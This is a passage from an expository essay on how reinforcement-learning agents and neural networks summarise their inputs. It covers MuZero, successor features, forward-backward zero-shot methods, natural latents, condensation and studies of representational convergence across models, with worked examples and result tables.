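A designer who knows the reward has good reason to accept this risk. When capacity is limited, a model fitted to best predict the next state may get the relevant values wrong, even though another model of the same size would get them exactly right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes being able to ignore irrelevant parts of the environment as an advantage over classical model learning.

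### What MuZero's model can evaluate

MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, uses a model of this kind. One network turns the current observation into an internal state, and a second predicts the next internal state and the reward for any action. A third predicts the value of an internal state and which actions the system is likely to choose there. Training compares these predictions with the rewards received and the results of MuZero's own searches. The model is not trained to reproduce the next observation.

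*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates different policies. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The model's errors for the policy that had collected the training data were close to zero over short horizons but kept growing up to the longest horizon used in training (five steps in Breakout and ten in the other two).

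The researchers then tested every sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error in predicting the sequence's total reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agents followed later. An agent cannot use a model to find a better policy if the model predicts too little reward for that policy. This pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

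These errors limit planning. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model itself. In Cart Pole, the search still worked somewhat, but much less well than with the environment's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the guidance restored, planning beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

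The experiments changed the policy but not the reward. But a new reward usually requires a new policy, and the models were least accurate for policies unlike those that produced their training data. A new reward may also depend on something that never affected the original reward, such as floor colour, which MuZero's internal state need not record. The study covers one algorithm in three simple environments. He and colleagues suggest that training a model to reconstruct observations might help it generalise when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

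### Rewards as weighted sums of features

A designer who expects the reward to change can store a separate prediction for each feature the reward might depend on. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) assumes that each step has a list of features φ and that the reward is their sum weighted by w, r = φ·w. The paper gives the example of an animal that values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry. Its surroundings stay the same, and only w changes.

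For each policy π, the agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the expected discounted totals of the features. The value of an action is then

Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w.

In the grid with the red tile, one feature can record reaching the goal and another entering the red tile. From the top-left tile, the direct policy of always going right has successor features (0.9, 1), and the detour through the bottom row has (0.81, 0). If only the goal counts, the weights are (1, 0), and the direct policy is better, with a value of 0.9 against 0.81. If entering the red tile carries a penalty of 0.5, the weights are (1, −0.5), and the detour is better, with a value of 0.81 against 0.4. The robot can switch routes without further training.

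It can also find policies that it never stored. In each state, the robot calculates the value of every action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose a new reward gives 1 for each entry to the red tile and nothing for the goal. The direct policy enters the tile once, and the detour never does. Once the robot is on the red tile, going left is worth 0.9, because the direct policy would then bring it back. The robot therefore goes back and forth. This policy is worth 5.26, the highest possible value for this reward.

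Barreto and colleagues prove that this method never does worse than the best stored policy if the stored values are exact. If those values are wrong by up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

A reward that is not a weighted sum of the features cannot be represented exactly. For example, no weighting of the two features above gives a reward for entering the top-left tile. A designer could add that reward as a third feature, but would have to anticipate the need for it. Successor features also depend on how the environment behaves. When Lehnert and colleagues moved the barrier in their grid, the old successor features no longer applied, but the grouping of tiles into columns still did.

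### One representation for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing the features in advance. They start from the discounted number of times a policy will take each action in each state. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the products, gives the policy's value. The same counts therefore work for every reward, but each policy and starting point has its own set.

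Their forward-backward method compresses the counts into two learned functions, each of which outputs d numbers. The forward function F describes where an agent will go, and the backward function B describes how it can get to a place. A vector z, also of d numbers, labels each policy. Training makes the product F(s,a,z)·B(s′,a′) match the number of visits to the pair (s′,a′) by policy z after it starts with action a in state s. When a reward r arrives, the agent calculates

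z = Σ r(s′,a′) B(s′,a′)

and then always takes the action that maximises F(s,a,z)·z. (In practice, the sum is an average over recorded data.)

Multiplying F(s,a,z) by the sum that defines z gives the number of visits to each pair times its reward, summed over all pairs. This is the value of action a under policy z. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, which makes it optimal. If F and B are exact, the agent can obtain an optimal policy for any reward without planning.

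Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that exactness requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. For six tiles and four actions, d must be at least 24, and for continuous states no finite d is enough.

With a smaller d, different rewards can produce the same z and so the same policy. A reward uncorrelated with B gives z = 0, the same as no reward. Zheng and colleagues prove that for some rewards the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large. Touati and Ollivier expected small representations to lose local detail first, and in a maze with four rooms an agent with d = 25 often stopped next to its goal. In the video game Ms. Pacman, with 148 possible destinations, about 100 dimensions were enough to match a method trained specifically to reach goals. The forward-backward agent could also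 handle rewards that method could not, such as reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden positions.

A designer can reduce the requirement by restricting the rewards. If every future reward will depend only on the agent's position, B can describe positions and omit the rest of the state. The agent can then handle any reward that is a function of position, including ones that are not weighted sums of chosen features.

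### Zero-shot results in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as performing well on a reward given at test time, with no further training or planning. The agent still needs training beforehand, and its experience during that training limits what it can do later. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that learning accurate visit counts requires data on many transitions, and it directs exploration towards the transitions the agent is most uncertain about. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls forward-backward training only "pseudo reward-free", because training already uses the vectors z that represent tasks.

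Zheng and colleagues also found that the usual proof that training converges does not apply, because F and the policies depend on each other. In an environment with only three states and three actions, training still left clear errors after 100,000 steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns visit counts only for the policy that collected the data, then improves that policy once for each new reward. Its errors fell below one in a million in the same environment, but one improvement may not be enough to reach an optimal policy.

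They reimplemented several methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The table gives average scores in five of the ten domains tested. The scores for the simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped are total rewards, and the others are percentages of successful attempts. HILP and ICVF learn something like a distance to each goal.

| Domain | ICVF | HILP | Forward-backward | One-step FB |
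|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Ant in a large maze | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Moving one cube | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |

One-step FB was the best method, or within 5% of the best, in five of the ten domains. But both forward-backward methods almost always failed to move a cube to its target, even though the theory covers every reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward for reaching one goal is hard for these methods because z then depends on B at a single point.

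Learning from images adds another step at which information can be lost. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined forward-backward learning with a different way of learning image features and policies. The average score rose from 126 to 396 for the walker, from 21 to 237 for the cheetah and from 318 to 398 for the quadruped. Both versions aimed to serve every reward, so much of the original shortfall came from how the agent learned its features and policies. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes because it made them together.

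### Agents trained on a shorter view

In the red-tile example, the robot fails because its summary leaves something out. An agent trained on a summary can also fail when it receives the full data. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that carry out 16 operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step, the prompt lists the existing tables and offers two tool calls. The full view shows the contents of every table, while the compact view shows only the contents needed for the correct next call.

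The researchers trained adapters (small sets of weights added to a language model) on one view and tested them on both. All adapters learned from the same correct actions. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 50, with three training runs for the smaller model and one for the larger.

| Model and training view | Tested on full view | Tested on compact view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, full | 45, 49, 35 | 24, 50, 46 |
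| 1.7 billion parameters, compact | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 50 |
| 8 billion parameters, full | 50 | 50 |
| 8 billion parameters, compact | 0 | 49 |

The adapters trained on compact views failed even though they had enough information. The full view includes everything in the compact view, and the list of existing tables is enough to determine which call can run.

However, the compact view also gives a hint, because the evaluator uses the correct call to choose which contents to show. Nie and colleagues tested the effect of this hint on an adapter trained on shorter tasks. The adapter completed none of 20 tasks with the full view, 7 with the full view and a prompt that named the relevant tables, and 19 with the compact view and the same hint. The hint therefore explains only part of the difference.

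Other adapters were trained on a view that shows the two newest tables, whichever call is correct. In three runs, these adapters completed 38, 44 and 43 of 50 tasks with that view, but only 2 of 50 each time with the full view. Recency can itself be a clue in a chain of operations, so this control does not show that a shorter prompt alone causes the effect.

In another test, both calls could run, and a single number in a table determined which was right. Adapters trained on the compact view chose correctly on both tasks in all 50 pairs when tested on that view, but in only 9 pairs when tested on the full view. Adapters trained on the full view were near chance even when tested on it. The compact view made the skill easier to learn, but the skill did not transfer to the full view. Training on a mix of the two views did not solve this in a small pilot with the original tasks. The resulting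 adapter completed all ten tasks with the compact view but only one with the full view, while an adapter trained only on the full view completed eight with that view.

The goal and the correct actions stayed the same, so these results concern transfer between views of a task, not transfer to a new reward. The pattern also does not always hold. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science tasks, the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on compact views made in a different way. Its action matched the reference action 79% of the time with compact views and 77% with full ones. In a small test of complete tasks, it finished 6 of 30 attempts with compact views and 8 of 30 with full views. The version trained on full views finished 7 of 30 with full views and none with compact ones.

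## Whether some summaries serve every observer

Only the full data can answer every possible question, so no smaller summary serves every observer. But most of the questions that observers with different goals ask might depend on the same few facts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, large systems have small summaries, and many kinds of mind learn to use the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a rotating gear. One observer may track its speed and another its temperature, but neither will track the thermal motion of one particular atom.

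The hypothesis comes mainly from John Wentworth, who also proved that an agent facing a rich enough set of games must remember how probable each state is.

### From chosen queries to distant effects

Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019) starts by defining an abstraction as something that keeps exactly the information relevant to a chosen set of queries. This is close to the definition of the coarsest state sufficient for a task family. For example, a street map of New York keeps what a traveller needs to answer questions about routes and distances, and omits potholes and power lines.

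Wentworth noticed that this definition is too easy to satisfy, because any piece of information is a perfect summary for the questions it answers. He therefore called an abstraction natural only if a large set of queries all require roughly the same information, and he treated this as a property of the system, not of the person studying it. For example, the temperature, volume and number of particles of a gas near equilibrium are enough to predict any other large-scale measurement of it.

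One reader objected that the usefulness of a concept still depends on someone's goals. If two friends want as many DNA strings as possible to have a prime MD5 hash (a number computed by scrambling the string), then whether a string's hash is prime is the most important fact about it to them. Wentworth accepted this but thought it mattered less than it seems, because writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with a very wide range of goals, while the hash helps with few. His reply depends on how one counts goals, and the 2019 definition provides no way to count them.

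Later versions replaced the large set of queries with information that matters far away. Chan and colleagues explain the reasoning with the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse can ignore how the cat's individual hairs move because noise soon washes out the effects, but the cat's position and direction have lasting effects. The same would be true if the mouse had another goal, so observers with different goals should end up tracking similar things.

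Wentworth's telephone theorem concerns chains of variables X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which each variable depends only on the one before it. By the data processing inequality, information about X₀ can never increase along the chain, so it must approach a limit. The theorem shows that only information passed on perfectly survives in that limit. For example, suppose a fair bit passes through relays that each flip it 10% of the time. After one relay, 0.53 bits of information about the original remain, and after ten, only 0.008 remain. If every relay also copies a second bit perfectly, none of the information about that bit is lost.

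Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the theorem, but they think it supports the hypothesis less than Wentworth had suggested. The theorem concerns infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply at moderate ones. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving summary is small, or that it divides into distinct concepts such as speed and temperature instead of arbitrary mixtures of the two. Wentworth told them that his proof of a related conjecture had failed and that he thought the conjecture was 80% likely to be false.

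### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoid infinite limits by proving a theorem about finite systems that tolerates small errors. A latent is a variable that an observer postulates to explain the data. Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common.
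2. Redundancy: an observer can work out Λ from either part alone.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with both biases equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 100. The batches are independent given the bias, and seeing either one leaves less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the bias. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. If each batch were a single flip, the batches would still be independent given the bias, but seeing one would leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so the redundancy condition would fail badly.

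A natural latent is a minimal sufficient summary of each part for predicting the other, so it still has a relevance variable, which is the rest of the system. It omits anything that concerns only one part, such as whether the seventh coin flip landed heads.

The main theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob can calculate it from any latent of his own that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. This is because either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to calculate Alice's latent. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. But the results are always equal, and a quantity is independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent is therefore constant once Bob's is fixed, which means each value of Bob's latent determines a single value of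 Alice's.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since the parts are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. So Alice can be sure that he can calculate her latent only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. When both observers use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

In the approximate version, Bob's uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, all in bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. The second batch predicts this majority to within 0.058 bits, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Since the batches are exactly independent given the bias, the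 theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. The majority is not itself a natural latent, because it does not distinguish a 60% coin from a 90% one and so leaves the batches dependent.

Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose two thermometers each read "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of readings occur, so an observer can calculate only a constant with certainty from either reading alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the thermometers agree. Alice could use the first reading as her latent and Bob the second. Both choices meet the mediation condition, but Bob would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

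The theorem gives conditions that guarantee translation, but it doesn't establish how often those conditions hold in the world. A gas at equilibrium seems to come close to meeting them. Any moderately large region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant regions are almost independent given the temperature.

### What the observers must already share

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same parts. Chan and colleagues had criticised earlier versions of the theory for depending on how the world is divided, and Wentworth and Lorell state the shared division as an assumption.

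The choice of variables can determine whether observers have a non-constant natural latent to share. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, and their positions have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. Either position reveals which side the particles are on, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is very nearly a natural latent. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The separation has the same distribution on both sides and is independent of the centre of mass, so the natural latent in this description is a constant, even though both descriptions contain exactly the same information.

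Whether a summary serves an observer also depends on how precisely the observer can measure. Temperature is a natural summary of a gas for observers who have limited precision and look far enough ahead. The usual summary of temperature, volume and number of particles serves even an observer who cares only about where one particular particle will be. Collisions magnify small errors so quickly that, with ordinary instruments, this observer soon cannot predict the position any better than that summary allows. The summary would not serve an observer who could measure every particle with extreme precision, or one who asked about the next instant.

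Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that capable observers extend their senses. People, for example, build cameras to detect infrared light, which they cannot see. If different minds keep building instruments to detect whatever might affect their goals, their concepts may become more alike. The theorem about natural latents does not imply this prediction about how minds develop.

Even observers who agree on the parts may be unable to translate between their latents in practice. Chan and colleagues point out that the theory does not account for how information is encoded, so Bob's latent could be a scrambled version of Alice's that no feasible decoder can unscramble. Wentworth acknowledged in 2019 that he had ignored computational limits, and he expected that a theory with such limits would not count scrambled information as an abstraction.

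The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model only by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Its adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the system it represents. A street map is adequate for a driver but not for an electrician looking for a cable. Parker's view is compatible with the mathematics of natural latents, which concerns one purpose, predicting one part of a system from another. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that a natural latent is the right summary for everybody.

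### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) starts from a list of questions, as Wentworth did in 2019, but rewards an organisation of the data that works for any combination of them. *Condensation* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares it to running an information desk. Each guest brings one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. An arrangement of the notebooks is penalised only for the amount of text the clerk fetches, not for storage or the clerk's thinking.

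Suppose one possible question is about fluid mechanics and the other is about population dynamics. Each answer needs five pages of its own, and both need the same ten pages on differential equations.

| How the desk arranges the text | Pages for one question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 20 | 20 |
| One notebook per question, each with the equations | 15 | 30 |
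| A separate notebook for the equations | 15 | 20 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others in every case, so choosing it does not require knowing how often each query is asked. A summary is perfect if, for every set of queries, the amount of information retrieved to answer them equals the joint entropy of the answers.

Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond. Two people who organise their knowledge well can therefore translate between their concepts. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) explains that if the concepts in both systems are well separated, meaning they bear on clearly different sets of questions, each concept in one system matches a single concept in the other. Otherwise, it may take a small group of concepts in one system to determine a single concept in the other.

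Two observers could summarise the same random walk, in which each position is a small random step from the last, in different ways. One could record the position at the halfway point, then at points that divide each half, and so on, while the other chooses different dividing points. No position in the first summary exactly matches one in the second, but each can be estimated from a few nearby positions in the second. It is an open problem whether the theory also applies to ordinary visual scenes, because the concepts there are not clearly separated by scale, as with a tree that has branches and branches that have twigs.

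A perfect condensation isn't always possible. In the earlier three-bit example, suppose guests may ask about an object's colour, its shape, or whether the two match. Each answer takes one bit and any two answers together take two bits, so perfect notebooks for these questions could not share any information, and the desk would need three separate one-bit notebooks. A guest who asks all three questions would then receive three bits, although two are enough to determine all the answers.

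The agreement also depends on the list of questions. Suppose one desk answers questions about colour and shape, and another answers questions about colour and the match, with each desk keeping one notebook per topic. Both desks are perfectly organised and hold the same total information, but the first desk's shape notebook shares no information with the second desk's match notebook.

Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what agents have in common than in a single correct way of representing the world. However, *Condensation* points out that his mathematics also picks out one correct set of concepts, up to relabelling, if the questions are fixed and a perfect condensation exists. The introduction also raises a doubt about the clerk's rule. If the clerk could choose notebooks more cleverly and storage were still free, the best arrangement would be to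 store a separate compressed answer to each possible request, with no shared concepts.

### Do trained networks come to agree?

Neither theory establishes what real learners do. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. They reported this even when one network had learned from images and the other from text. They argued that this happens because all these networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

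Two networks may use vectors of different lengths, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. One measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many the two lists share. Others, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. When vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, the similarity measure CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

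To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and texts and repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the part of each score that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. The table shows how strongly each measure of similarity correlated with the language model's ability.

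| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall arrangement of the inputs | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which ten inputs are closest to each input | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better language models therefore match vision models more closely in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local relationships. The corrected correlations for the other two measures are still positive, but the researchers see no systematic rise with scale.

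*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses these results to argue that some of the reported convergence may be spurious correlation, and calls for tests based on how networks use their representations. The argument about spurious correlation applies to the scores that fell after correction, but not to the agreement about neighbours, because shuffling the pairs would have exposed chance agreement there too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast in the table may not be between local and global structure.

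A researcher comparing representations must also decide which differences to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that ignoring too many or too few determines the result in advance. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear transformation relates them, any two networks will typically match, however little they have in common, provided the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Networks with different designs and training goals will generally fail to match if all distances between vectors must be the same in both representations.

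Agreement also does not show that a representation is good for a particular question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' representations were more alike on problems they collectively failed (CKA 0.897) than on those they collectively solved (0.830). Differences in the number of problems can distort CKA, but a measure based on nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. Probes that predicted whether one model would answer correctly also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy, but the information they used had little causal influence on the answers.

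### The world, the data or the training goals

Networks could form similar representations because they have captured the same structure in the world, because they learned from similar data, or because their designers trained them for similar tasks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for separating these explanations. The researchers showed 162 vision models 22,248 photographs from 1,854 categories of object. For each model, they calculated how similarly it represented every pair of photographs, then broke this pattern down into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or one that is high for food. They measured a dimension's universality by how closely it matched its nearest counterpart in each of the other models, averaged across those models and corrected for chance.

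The dimensions' universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically matched at about 0.84. Human raters judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images at least partly by object or concept. They could find no meaning in 78% of the least universal ones.

A summary that kept only the universal dimensions would still be a poor choice for many queries. These dimensions varied mostly between categories of object, whereas the model-specific dimensions varied more within a category and reflected features such as colour and texture. Someone who wanted to know which way a chair was facing might need a dimension that few models share. The model-specific dimensions also contributed as much as the universal ones to each model's overall pattern of similarities.

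Mahner and colleagues then compared models that differed mainly in one respect.

| What varied | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 64 trained to classify ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Training task | 23 with the same design and data | Large difference, with object and scene classification highest |
| Amount of data | 6 trained on ImageNet, 6 on a larger version | No significant difference |
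| Source of images | 4 that differed only in training data | 0.056 for faces only, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

They conclude that no single factor explains universality and that it reflects a general property of learned visual representations. But shared goals and data may explain more of it than this suggests. Changing only the task made a large difference, and training on faces alone roughly halved universality compared with training on varied objects. Some of the other comparisons included too few models to rule out an effect. For instance, the estimated difference between two kinds of self-supervised training was large but, with ten models, not statistically significant.

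Seven models trained on different collections of web images had unusually similar universality scores. But the models had the same design and training objective, so one would expect them to vary less than models chosen at random. The collections also have a common origin, since people decided what to photograph and post online.

Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in a visual area of macaque brains (r = 0.74) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76). Macaques do not learn to see from captioned web images, so shared training data cannot be the whole explanation. However, macaques and humans have similar eyes and many of the same needs, and the test used photographs of everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks that humans find useful. Universality rose in eight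 of the nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements. This result is consistent with an explanation based on shared human goals as well as one based on the world.

A better test would vary the three factors separately in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the hidden variables. Every network could have the same design, and the researchers would compare networks on matched recordings of the same scenes and correct the scores for chance. The table shows how much two networks should agree if only one explanation is right.

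| What the two networks share | If the world explains agreement | If the data explain it | If the goals explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world, but not the sensors, recordings or goals | High | Low | Low |
| The world and recordings, but not the goals | High | High | Low |
| The goals, but not the recordings or the way hidden variables are related | Low | Low | High |

Real networks will probably show a mixture, so the size of each effect would matter more than whether it exists. The comparison of training tasks by Mahner and colleagues resembles the second row, and its result suggests that goals play an important role. Tests that pair photographs with text only partly match the first row, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. A closer test would train one network on camera images and another on sonar echoes, collected at different times and places by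 machines that people had not aimed at anything in particular. If the two networks grouped the same scenes together, neither shared recordings nor human choices about what to record could easily explain it.
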